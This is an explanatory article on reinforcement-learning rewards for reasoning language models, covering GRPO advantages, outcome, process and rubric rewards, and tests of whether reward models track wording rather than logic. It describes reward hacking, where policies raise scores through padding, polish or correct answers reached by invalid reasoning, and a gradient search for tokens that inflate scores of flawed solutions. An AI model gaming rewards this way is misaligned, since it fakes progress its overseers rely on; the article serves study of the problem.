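# Reward models that score surface features instead of reasoning, and whether taxonomy-based or rubric-based rewards help

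## How rewards train reasoning models, and what separates surface from structure

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward. Developers use this method to build reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and it has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. However, the model learns to produce whatever scores well, and the score can correlate more strongly with an answer's length, layout or tone than with the validity of its argument. One proposed remedy replaces the single overall score with explicit categories of reasoning quality, or with written criteria for each question.

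### The training loop

A training step starts with a prompt, such as a competition math problem. The model being trained, called the policy, samples several answers with enough randomness that they differ, and a scoring procedure gives each a number. The algorithm then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, an answer's advantage is the result of comparing its score with the group's scores.

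*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a training run that followed this pattern. Each of the run's 10,400 steps used 512 answers, 16 sampled for each of 32 questions. The policy's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The policy had no worked human solutions to imitate during the run.

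GRPO updates the model using each answer's score, without any information about why the answer scored 1 rather than 0. When an answer scores above its group's average, GRPO makes the whole answer more likely, including any wrong steps.

### Where the score comes from

The simplest source of reward is an answer checker, a program that compares the final answer with a known correct one. DeepSeek-AI had the model put its answers to mathematics problems in a box so that a rule could find and check them, and ran its code against a fixed set of test cases. Another rule added an equally weighted reward for placing the reasoning between designated tags. The accuracy reward is an outcome reward, meaning that it depends only on the final answer. In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) judge that such rewards need few resources and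 are hard to exploit. These rewards require a question with a checkable answer.

An outcome reward model is trained to score a finished answer to a question with one number. Pan and colleagues trace the idea to Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 work on GSM8K, a widely used set of math problems. When a question has no single correct answer, developers can train the model on pairs of answers with the better one labeled. DeepSeek-AI used 66,000 such pairs to train a reward model for helpfulness on general user requests. Another language model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. The company also kept preferred and rejected answers comparable in length across the dataset, because the reward model could have learned to reward length if the preferred answers had been longer.

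A process reward model (PRM) scores every step, so a single score for the whole solution requires a rule for combining the step scores. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses the last score for the Skywork PRMs, which estimate the chance of eventual success, and the lowest score for a Qwen PRM, which looks for the first error. Suppose a four-line solution has a sign error in the third line, and a PRM gives the lines 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. The solution would earn 0.6 under the last-score rule and 0.2 under the lowest-score rule.

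Training a PRM also requires labels for individual steps. Human annotators can supply them, but this is expensive. A common shortcut, which Pan and colleagues describe, is to sample many continuations from each step and count how many reach the correct answer. A step can then get a good label from continuations that reached the answer through invalid reasoning, so PRMs trained this way share some of the weakness of outcome rewards.

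A verifier can also score an answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained policies this way on medical and science questions. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours, the rubric has seven items. They include applying the right formula (weight 5), recommending about 150 milliequivalents (weight 5), explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first (weight 4) and showing that the full correction comes to 780 milliequivalents (weight 3). In one version of the method, a language model acts as the verifier and marks each item as met or not met, and the weighted total becomes the reward. The rest is standard GRPO training, with sixteen answers sampled and scored per prompt. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an answer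 checker is a rubric with a single item, "matches the known answer".

### Surface features and reasoning structure

Take the problem of reducing 16/64 to lowest terms, and three answers to it.

- Answer A: "Divide top and bottom by 16: 1/4."
- Answer B: "To simplify this fraction, we first look for what the numerator and the denominator have in common. Both are multiples of 16. Dividing each by the common factor of 16 leaves 1 in the numerator and 4 in the denominator. The answer is therefore 1/4."
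- Answer C: "To simplify this fraction, we first look for what the numerator and the denominator have in common. Both contain the digit 6. Cancelling the common 6 leaves 1 in the numerator and 4 in the denominator. The answer is therefore 1/4."

B and C look almost identical, but B uses the same argument as A, even though A looks different from both. C uses a different argument, which is wrong because a digit is not a factor. Cancelling the 2s in 12/24 the same way would give 1/4, but the fraction equals 1/2.

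A surface feature is a property of an answer, such as wording, length, layout, tone, or stock phrases, that can change while the reasoning stays the same. Reasoning structure consists of the claims an answer makes, how each follows from earlier ones and from the question, and whether all the needed steps are there. Going from A to B changes only the surface, while going from B to C keeps most of the surface but breaks the structure.

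In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for reward models in general. They separate causal attributes such as factuality and relevance, which determine how good an answer is for a given question, from spurious attributes such as length and formatting, which only correlate with quality in the training data. They assume that the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes.

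Surface and structure are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Longer answers tend to be more complete, since leaving out a needed step makes an answer shorter. Developers also sometimes want a surface property for its own sake. DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, which made it easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Whether rewarding layout or tone is a fault depends on the reward's purpose, and it probably is one if the reward is supposed to train reasoning.

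An answer checker gives A, B and C the same full mark. The cancelled sixes come from Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, who studied solutions that reach the correct answer by unsound reasoning. Four annotators went through the output of a small model, Qwen3-4B, after training with an outcome reward, and the researchers sorted the flaws into six kinds:

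| Kind of flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2, 3 and declaring a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Confused working, then the correct result with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming a triangle is equilateral when the best case happens to be | 18 |
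| Irrelevant errors | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Memorized answers probably explain part of the miracle steps. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. A model that can already retrieve the answer does not need a valid derivation, and an outcome reward reinforces the correct answer with or without one.

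Leading models of 2025 also sometimes reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. The researchers tested them on 32 problems that the small model had only ever got right for bad reasons. The rate of correct answers with unsound reasoning ranged from 4 in 29 for GPT-5 to 12 in 25 for o4-mini. Because the problems were chosen to be difficult in this way, these rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary questions.

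### Two properties of a good reward, and two faults

A good reward for reasoning should stay about the same when only the wording changes and fall when the logic is broken. Tiwari and colleagues call these properties style invariance and logic sensitivity, and define both by the change in reward, ΔR = R(edited answer) − R(original answer). Rewording an answer (A to B) should leave ΔR near zero, and corrupting its argument (B to C) should push ΔR far below zero.

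Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, set out the invariance condition separately and treat sensitivity to changed meaning as a complementary question. They also note that exactly equivalent answers are hard to construct. For example, putting quotation marks around an answer preserves its meaning, but a reader could fairly mark it down for style. So they mostly apply the same kind of edit to a good answer and a bad one, and check whether the good one still ranks higher.

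A reward can pass one test and fail the other. A scorer that gave every answer 0.5 would be perfectly invariant but useless. An answer checker is nearly invariant, provided it can find the final answer, but it fails on sensitivity whenever bad logic leads to the right result. "Scoring surface features" therefore loosely covers two faults, oversensitivity to wording and failure to detect bad logic, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the other.

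Trained reward models show both. Wu and colleagues found oversensitivity when they swapped the final-answer formats of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions, which could cut ranking accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Tiwari and colleagues found nearly the reverse in two PRMs. Rephrasing and padding moved most scores by less than 0.1, but the Qwen model kept its scores high when the researchers paired a solution with an unrelated question, and the Skywork model only weakly penalized false assumptions planted in the reasoning. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing the problem statement barely changed reward scores, whereas altering numbers or disrupting the flow of the reasoning changed them considerably. Those models responded to whether a solution was internally consistent, and much less to whether it answered the question.

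Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs work mainly as fluency detectors. The PRMs' insensitivity to rewording is compatible with this conclusion, because a language model, GPT-4o, reworded the solutions and they were still fluent. A scorer could give both versions similar scores and still give full marks to a fluent solution with fallacious reasoning.

Reward models score surface features partly because of how they are trained. If preferred answers in the training pairs tend to be longer or better formatted, then length and formatting predict the label. Srivastava and colleagues note that the standard training objective does not require the model to separate these features from real quality. Pan and colleagues add that the space of possible texts is so large that even a small rewording can produce an input unlike anything in the training data. The model must then extrapolate to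 score it.

### Reward hacking and the appeal of explicit criteria

Reward hacking means raising the reward without the improvement that its designers meant it to measure. It requires no intent. When a sampled answer scores well for a bad reason, the update makes similar answers more likely. A reward model's oversensitivity lets the policy gain reward by changing its wording, and its blindness lets broken arguments go unpenalized. The common forms that Pan and colleagues list include reasoning that never gets to solving the problem, overly short steps, meaningless repetition, and correct answers reached through incorrect logic.

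DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models, either outcome or process, for reasoning tasks, largely on these grounds, having observed that they were open to hacking in large-scale training. It had no checker for general requests, so it used preference-based rewards there, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage, because more steps with them could lead to hacking. A checker makes sense for mathematics because polish cannot raise the score, but it still gives answer C full marks.

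A taxonomy is a fixed set of categories of reasoning quality or error that applies across prompts, while a rubric is a list of weighted criteria, often written for one prompt. People hoped that either would help because length and polish are less able to sway the score when a grader answers a narrow question, such as whether a cancelled quantity is a common factor, than when it gives one overall mark.

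Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat global principles and prompt-specific rubrics as the same kind of object, differing in how much the criteria depend on the question. Another survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), argues for combining criteria with a checker, because a right-or-wrong reward carries no information about the reasoning behind an answer. The rubric total is still what *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a proxy objective, and a language model makes the yes-or-no judgments that go into it.

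## Why a reward that follows surface variation teaches little

GRPO compares each answer's score only with the others in its group, so small differences can matter a great deal. If a reward model scores every answer to a prompt between 0.6 and 0.8, the reward affects the policy only through the differences within that range, whether they come from a missing step or a smoother opening sentence.

### From scores to advantages

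For a group of answers with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm multiplies each answer's advantage by the gradient of that answer's log-probability, the direction of parameter change that makes the answer more likely. An answer with an advantage of 2 therefore gets twice the weight of an answer with an advantage of 1.

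When all the rewards in a group are equal, the numerator and denominator of each advantage are both zero. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention of setting these advantages to zero. The policy then learns nothing from the group, even if all its answers share a serious flaw. Equal rewards are common when answers are scored only as right or wrong. A policy that solves a problem 90% of the time will get all eight answers right in about 43% of groups of eight.

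If the rewards differ at all, dividing by their standard deviation makes the squared advantages add up to the number of answers, so the group's total weight is fixed. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that no advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in a group of G answers. In a group of four, an answer reaches this maximum of 1.73 when it is the only correct one, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and also when it scores 0.71 and the other three score 0.70. In a group of two, the advantages depend only on which reward is higher, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

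### Three groups of four answers

Suppose the policy samples four answers to the 16/64 problem. In groups (a) and (b), the first two answers are terse and valid, while the last two are polished but cancel the sixes. In group (c), all four answers give the same valid argument in slightly different words. The scores are invented.

| Group | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
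| (a) Reward model alone | 0.62, 0.58, 0.80, 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.092 | −0.76, −1.19, +1.19, +0.76 |
| (b) Same answers, plus 0.5 for validity | 1.12, 1.08, 0.80, 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.161 | +1.12, +0.87, −0.87, −1.12 |
| (c) One argument, four wordings | 0.70, 0.71, 0.69, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.007 | 0, +1.41, −1.41, 0 |

In group (a), both valid answers get negative advantages, so the update makes the sound argument less likely and the digit-cancelling more likely.

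The validity bonus in group (b) reverses the signs of the advantages only because it is large enough. It must exceed 0.22, the gap between 0.80 and 0.58, for both valid answers to outrank both invalid ones. A bonus of 0.1 would leave both valid answers with negative advantages. Some of the original preference also remains between the two valid answers, where a 0.04 difference in score produces a 0.25 difference in advantage.

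There is nothing to learn about reasoning in group (c), but the division turns a hundredth of a point into an advantage of 1.41, larger than any in the other two groups.

A single extreme score distorts the advantages in a different way. If the last answer in group (b) contained a phrase that the reward model overrated by 3 points, its advantage would become +1.72, and those of the two valid answers would fall to −0.47 and −0.51. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* analyzes the general effect, in which normalization hides the size of the outlier and can nearly erase the differences among the other answers.

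Dropping the division fixes group (c), where the advantages would shrink to 0, +0.01, −0.01 and 0. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that the variant Dr. GRPO does this, while the variant DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update. A third option is to divide by the spread of the whole training batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) compares this with group scaling for language models that make recommendations, where the rewards are estimated from a limited number of people's responses. When the differences within a group are no larger than the estimation noise, group scaling still gives advantages of magnitude around 1 with random signs, while batch scaling keeps the advantages small.

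Some experimental evidence supports dropping the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes GRPO training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on open-ended requests, with a reward model trained on preference pairs. Dropping the division raised the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, from 48.7% to 52.6%. It made little difference with right-or-wrong mathematics rewards, which contain no such noise. These results fit the explanation, although GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval comparisons and may itself have surface preferences.

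Neither alternative helps in group (a). Without the division, the valid answers there still get negative values (−0.07 and −0.11), so training makes them less likely.

### How much of the reward reflects quality

Write the reward as R = Q + S, where Q is the answer's structural quality and S is the contribution of its surface. Suppose that Q and S vary independently across answers, with standard deviations s_q and s_s. The covariance of R with Q is then the variance of Q, s_q², and the variance of R is s_q² + s_s². Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives

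corr(R, Q) = s_q² / (s_q × √(s_q² + s_s²)) = s_q / √(s_q² + s_s²)

With s_q = 0.1 and s_s = 0.3, the correlation between quality and reward is 0.32. In a large group, an answer whose quality is one standard deviation above average would get an expected advantage of 0.32, compared with 1 if surface features had no effect. If both terms follow normal distributions, the better of two answers gets the higher reward only about 60% of the time. More samples can compensate for random noise, but the policy would need roughly ten times as many (1/0.32²) for an equally clear signal.

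Assuming that polish is independent of validity can make the reward look better than it is. In group (a), the more polished responses tended to be invalid, and the correlation between score and validity is −0.98. The bonus in group (b) raises the correlation to +0.99.

The effect of S, the surface component of the reward, depends on whether it consistently favors the same features. If S is random, a given wording is rewarded in one group and penalized in the next, so these effects mostly cancel and the policy still learns about quality, but more slowly. If S is higher for long answers on every prompt, every group pushes the policy toward longer answers, and more training data makes it more long-winded.

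The gradient of the average reward is the gradient of average Q plus the gradient of average S. If S is random noise, the second term is zero, because changing the policy can't alter the average of S. If S is a systematic preference, the second term points towards the preferred surface features, and larger samples only make the estimate of that direction more precise. The policy can probably also raise S more easily than Q, since adding a paragraph takes less skill than repairing an argument.

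The errors of trained reward models fall somewhere between random noise and consistent bias. These models generally give the same text the same score, so their errors are not random each time, but an error that depends on a quirk of one prompt may not recur often enough for the policy to exploit it. The overall correlation is only a rough guide to the danger, because errors among the highest-scoring answers matter most.

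### Reward variance and the speed of learning

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on training time that depends on how widely the reward varies across a policy's answers. Let V be the average variance of the reward across the initial policy's answers to a prompt. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order V^(−1/3), so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The limit applies to both the reward used in training and the true reward it stands in for.

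A reward model can therefore rank every pair of answers correctly and still train the policy extremely slowly, if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove that for any initial policy there is such a model, as well as an almost completely inaccurate one that trains the policy quickly. The inaccurate model in the proof is a special case, though, because it gives a much higher score to one answer that really is good and gets nearly all the other comparisons wrong.

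They tested the theory by training a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with seven reward functions. One reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. Another function kept ArmoRM's ranking but squeezed the scores together, and training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models with a wider spread of scores. After one pass through the data, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain in the true reward, at 0.94. Seven reward functions are few for estimating correlations, and one was built to have low variance.

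Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMR1*, who train models that reason about images and text, prove a bound in the other direction, which they call the variance-progress theorem:

expected gain from one update ≥ (η × c / 4) × reward variance

Here η is the step size and c is a positive constant. Razin and colleagues' result means that low variance makes learning slow, while this bound guarantees a minimum gain when variance is high. Leng and colleagues first prove it for REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without the division, and then argue that it holds for GRPO with different constants.

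Both results are compatible with group (c), where a tiny variance produced a full-sized update. The first theorem concerns training without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and the second concerns progress measured in units of reward. The rewards in group (c) differ by hundredths of a point, so a large change in the model's parameters may raise the reward by only about a hundredth of a point.

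Both theorems hold under idealized conditions. Razin and colleagues assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. Their results comparing reward models also assume a policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer, so learning one answer doesn't affect similar ones. A language model shares its parameters across answers, so it can learn a habit such as padding and carry it over to new prompts.

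Leng and colleagues assume that the average reward changes smoothly with the parameters, that the step is small, and that the squared size of the gradient is at least c times the reward variance. If a coin toss decided each answer's reward, the variance would be high, but no change in the policy could raise the average, so the gradient would be zero and the last condition would fail. The theorem therefore does not cover purely random noise. A systematic preference for polish can satisfy the condition, since the policy can learn to write polished answers, and the guaranteed gain would then be in polish.

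### Why more variance does not help when it comes from wording

In the earlier example, the total reward variance was 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. Doubling the surface term's standard deviation to 0.6 raises the variance to 0.37, which makes the reward look almost four times better if judged by variance alone, but its correlation with quality falls from 0.32 to 0.16.

In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest reward variance for every initial policy and the largest gains in its own score. Because it was inaccurate, these gains did not lead to a higher true reward. The experiments do not show that wording caused the inaccuracy, but the outcome would be the same if it did.

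Other measures of usable signal have the same problem. Liu and colleagues track the share of prompts whose answers do not all receive the same reward. For a right-or-wrong reward with pass rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), so a prompt drops out exactly when its answers are all correct or all wrong. This measure is sensible for an answer checker, but a reward model that outputs decimals almost never gives two different texts the same score. Nearly every prompt would therefore count as usable, including group (c). Rubric totals can tie, so the share is more informative for them.

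Length can affect this measure, as it does with the reward in the second stage of SCOPE-RL. That reward scores correct answers by the kinds of step they contain and deliberately gives longer ones lower scores. If two correct answers contained only useful steps, but one had ten steps and the other twenty, they would score about 0.45 and 0.40, and that difference alone would make the prompt count as usable.

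Choosing prompts by reward variance carries a similar risk. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance. The reward's contribution to the gradient grew with the variance. The contribution from regularization, the terms that keep the policy varied and close to its starting point, stayed flat and dominated on low-variance prompts. Wang and colleagues link this to "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning varies between attempts at one prompt but is much the same across different prompts. As a remedy, they trained only on the highest-variance prompts, which improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code execution.

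Variance is probably a good proxy for signal in tasks like these, where much of the reward depends on success or failure. Wang and colleagues distinguish meaningful reward differences from noise due to sampling and the environment, but their filter cannot. With a surface-sensitive reward model, the same filter would favor the prompts where wording changes the score most.

Leng and colleagues select prompts partly by how diverse the sampled reasoning is, arguing that diverse reasoning guarantees some variance in the chance of success. The argument does not hold, because their premise, that similar chains of reasoning have similar chances of success, only puts an upper limit on the variance. Very different texts could still all succeed equally often, as four rewordings of one proof would. In their experiments, selecting by diversity alone gave an average score of 51.0 across five benchmarks,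 the lowest of the five weightings they tried. The best weighting, which put 80% on the mix of right and wrong outcomes, scored 52.3. The gap is small enough that chance could explain it.

Artificial variance in rewards also teaches little. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers a group in which every answer is correct and adds made-up samples with zero reward. This gives the correct answers positive advantages, which grow without limit as more samples are added. The added zeros do not show which correct answer reasons best, and the paper reports that larger advantages do not improve performance.

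*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* tests a reward that multiplies the score for correctness by the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer in the group. Correct answers to the same math problem could therefore receive different rewards only because of their phrasing. The policy often raised its reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about the problem's difficulty. Its average accuracy on four math competitions was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for ordinary GRPO, although it did slightly better than GRPO when allowed 128 attempts per problem. A version that instead used a trained classifier to judge whether two solutions differed in meaning reached 26.9%.

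## Tests that change the wording or the logic and watch the score

Without training a policy, researchers can estimate how much a reward model's score depends on wording. They edit the wording or the argument of a finished answer and compare the scores before and after. In the previous section's notation, changing the wording shows how far the surface term S can move the reward, and changing the argument shows how much the reward responds to quality, Q.

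### Removing the question or part of the solution

Xu and colleagues tested four reward models for mathematics: two Skywork PRMs with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, one an outcome reward model and the other a PRM. The questions ranged from the grade-school problems of GSM8K to olympiad problems. The researchers made six changes to what the reward model received:

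- They removed the question.
- They removed the first half of the solution's steps.
- They removed the second half of the steps.
- They removed all the steps and left only the boxed final answer.
- They paired the solution with a different question.
- They replaced the numbers in the question with random ones.

The researchers first measured the absolute difference between the original score and the new one, using the smaller Skywork model and 32 solutions per question. Removing the question generally changed the score least, and removing all the steps changed it more than the other cuts. Random numbers in the question also had a large effect, especially on GSM8K. The researchers published these results only as distribution plots, and because the differences are absolute, readers can't tell whether a cut raised or lowered the score.

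The clearest figures come from their second experiment, on best-of-N selection. A policy writes N solutions to each question, and the one with the highest reward becomes its answer. If an edit makes the reward model worse at ranking solutions, the selected answers become less accurate. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over four problem sets.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork PRM 1.5B, N = 16 | Llama outcome model, N = 8 | Llama PRM, N = 8 |
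|---|---|---|---|
| None (one solution, no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Different question | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Removing the question lowered accuracy only slightly for the Skywork model, but selection with that model had improved accuracy by only 2.1 points. Differences this small are also noisy. With eight samples instead of sixteen, the same model selected better answers on one benchmark when it scored only the first half of each solution (87.0%) than when it scored the full solution (84.6%). The Llama outcome model is more informative because selection with it improved accuracy by 10.4 points. Removing the question reduced that gain by 3.0 points, about as much as removing half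 of the steps. The claim that the question matters little therefore fits the Skywork models better than the Llama outcome model.

Replacing the question with a different one reduced the benefit of selection more than removing the question did. It eliminated the benefit for both Llama models, so these models did use the question when they had one. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a consistency check, in which the model compares the numbers and topic of the question with those of the solution without working out whether the solution is right. That is plausible, but a lower score is also correct here, because a solution to another problem is a wrong answer. Removing the question does not make the solution wrong, and a solution that begins "Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back" also reveals much of the problem. The small effect of removal is therefore weaker evidence against comprehension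 than it first seems.

None of the six changes makes a single inference invalid and leaves everything else unchanged, as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 does. The researchers disrupted the reasoning only by removing steps, not by reordering them.

### Eight edits to two process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues come closer to testing the logic itself. They had GPT-4o make eight kinds of edit to examples from ProcessBench, a collection of math solutions in which people have marked the errors. Four should not change the score: rephrasing, adding words, removing words, and reordering clauses within a step. The other four remove the question, replace it with a mismatched one, change its numbers, or plant a false assumption in the reasoning. In one edited solution, the planted assumption is that two unknown numbers are both greater than 20.

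The table gives the mean change in score on a scale from 0 to 1, with the standard deviation in brackets. Both models have 7 billion parameters.

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |
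| Different question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption planted | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |

Rewording changed the average score by 0.01 to 0.04. Changes to the logic had much larger effects. A false assumption lowered a solution's score by 0.78 with the Qwen model but by only 0.15 with the Skywork model. Skywork's scores fell more when the question was missing than when the argument had a flaw.

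The paper's prose and captions do not always match these figures. According to the prose, the Skywork model reliably penalizes mismatched questions, with a peak near −0.8, while the Qwen model mostly keeps its scores high. In the table, however, the Qwen model has the larger average drop. The Skywork model's mean change is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of solutions can have lost 0.8 or more, which is too few for reliable detection. The paper is also inconsistent about planted assumptions. According to one caption, the Qwen model misses them, but the prose describes a spike at −1 and a second group of scores that barely moved. That would fit the table if the model caught roughly four in five of the assumptions. The prose, captions and table agree that rewording has little effect and that the Skywork model reacts weakly to planted assumptions, so these are the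 safest findings.

Part of the gap between the models may come from how they combine step scores. The Qwen model uses the lowest step score, so one low-scoring step gives the whole solution a low score. The Skywork model uses the last step score, so the score can recover after a bad step. Starting scores also limit how far a score can fall, since a solution that begins at 0.3 cannot lose more than 0.3, but the table does not include them.

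The models may be slightly less stable under rewording than they appear. The researchers manually reviewed pairs whose score had changed by more than 0.5 and discarded faulty ones, but for the wording edits, this extra check applied only to results that counted against stability. Even a shift of 0.05 can matter. If all of a policy's answers to a prompt score within 0.1 of each other, shifts of that size can reorder them, and GRPO will turn the new order into full-sized advantages.

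In a separate test, Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to search for tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. The search worked very well on the smaller Skywork model but not on the Qwen model.

### Reward models that do react to wording

Other reward models are much less stable. Length is the best-known case. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that reward scores correlate strongly with text length, according to a summary by Xu and colleagues. A later benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), tests whether reward models resist style biases and detect subtle changes in content, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025).

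In the broadest test of rewording, reWordBench, Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of edit to the questions and answers in an older benchmark, RewardBench. Some edits follow fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate ordinary noise, including paraphrases, typing errors and speech-recognition errors. A third set targets particular subjects, for example by renaming the variables in a program. The researchers tested ten of the highest-ranked reward models: seven that output a score and three language models that choose between two answers. All ten lost accuracy, and neither the larger models nor the language models were clearly less affected. Of the seven scoring models, the one that was most accurate on the original questions lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

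Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward model and measured the effect of paraphrasing separately from that of the other edits. On reasoning questions, which cover programming and arithmetic, the model ranked the better answer first 86.6% of the time. Paraphrasing lowered this accuracy by 4.9 points, and the other edits lowered it by 21.9. On safety questions, paraphrasing lowered accuracy more (11.8 points) than the other edits did (9.1).

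They then retrained the model with a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. On reasoning questions, the drop in accuracy from the other edits shrank from 21.9 to 16.6 points, even though the training data contained only paraphrases of answers to general requests. The drop from paraphrasing grew slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5 points, and accuracy on the unedited questions fell to 84.9%. Still, when each reward model picked the best of 64 samples, a language model judge preferred the retrained model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons.

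Reward models can also favor one correct answer over another that is equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 102 questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where a reward model has no reason to prefer red to green. To do well, the model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scoring correct answers. The 21 top models listed in the paper score between 67.2 and 90.6 out of 100 on these questions. This is not a test of rewording, because red and green are different answers, but it measures how strongly a reward model favors some correct answers over others. GRPO would train on those preferences whenever a group contained only correct answers.

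### Why the results differ

Tiwari and colleagues found that rewording hardly changes the average score given by two reward models. Wu and colleagues found ten reward models that are sensitive to rewording, but they counted how often the worse of two answers overtakes the better one. Small changes in score can cause many such reversals if the original scores are close.

Suppose rewording moves each score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, the Skywork figure for rephrasing. If the movements are independent and normally distributed, two answers whose scores start 0.02 apart will swap places about 39% of the time, while two that start 0.3 apart will almost never swap. A reward model whose scores change little on average can therefore still be unreliable at ranking answers with similar scores.

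The edits also differ. GPT-4o's rewordings are fluent, and a reward model's training data probably includes a lot of similar text. Typing errors and unusual layouts are further from that data. The results for Wu and colleagues' own model support this explanation, since its accuracy on reasoning questions fell far more with the other edits than with paraphrasing. Nobody tested the two PRMs on those harsher edits, so the PRMs may not be as stable under them.

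The models' training is probably a third reason. Length and layout can influence preference labels more than they can influence a PRM's labels for individual steps. Tiwari and colleagues suggest the two PRMs have largely overcome the length and style biases of earlier reward models. With only two PRMs, both for mathematics, it is too early to say whether this is true of PRMs in general.

Some of the reversals in reWordBench may also be legitimate, because some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning. Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand.

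### Correct answers that checkers reject

An answer checker ignores the wording of the reasoning, but the wording of the final answer can still affect the score. A checker that expects "3 hours" may reject "180 minutes". In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with three popular checkers for mathematics. They collected 8,000 answers to questions from four training datasets and used GPT-4o's judgments as the standard, after confirming on 1,000 examples that these closely matched human judgments.

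When the checkers graded answers from a strong reasoning model, more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. However, they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, one checker accepted only 47%. The checkers also accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, because the questions that only those models can solve tend to have more complicated answers. This problem is likely to grow as the models being trained improve.

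These rejections affect training even when the policy makes no mistakes. If a checker accepts each correct answer with probability 0.86, independently of the others, then a group of eight correct answers will contain at least one rejection 70% of the time. If only one answer in the group is rejected, it gets an advantage of −2.65, the lowest possible value, because its result is in an unexpected form. In practice, the rejections probably cluster on questions with awkward answers, so fewer groups would be affected. If the checker rejects every answer to a question, the policy learns nothing from that question.

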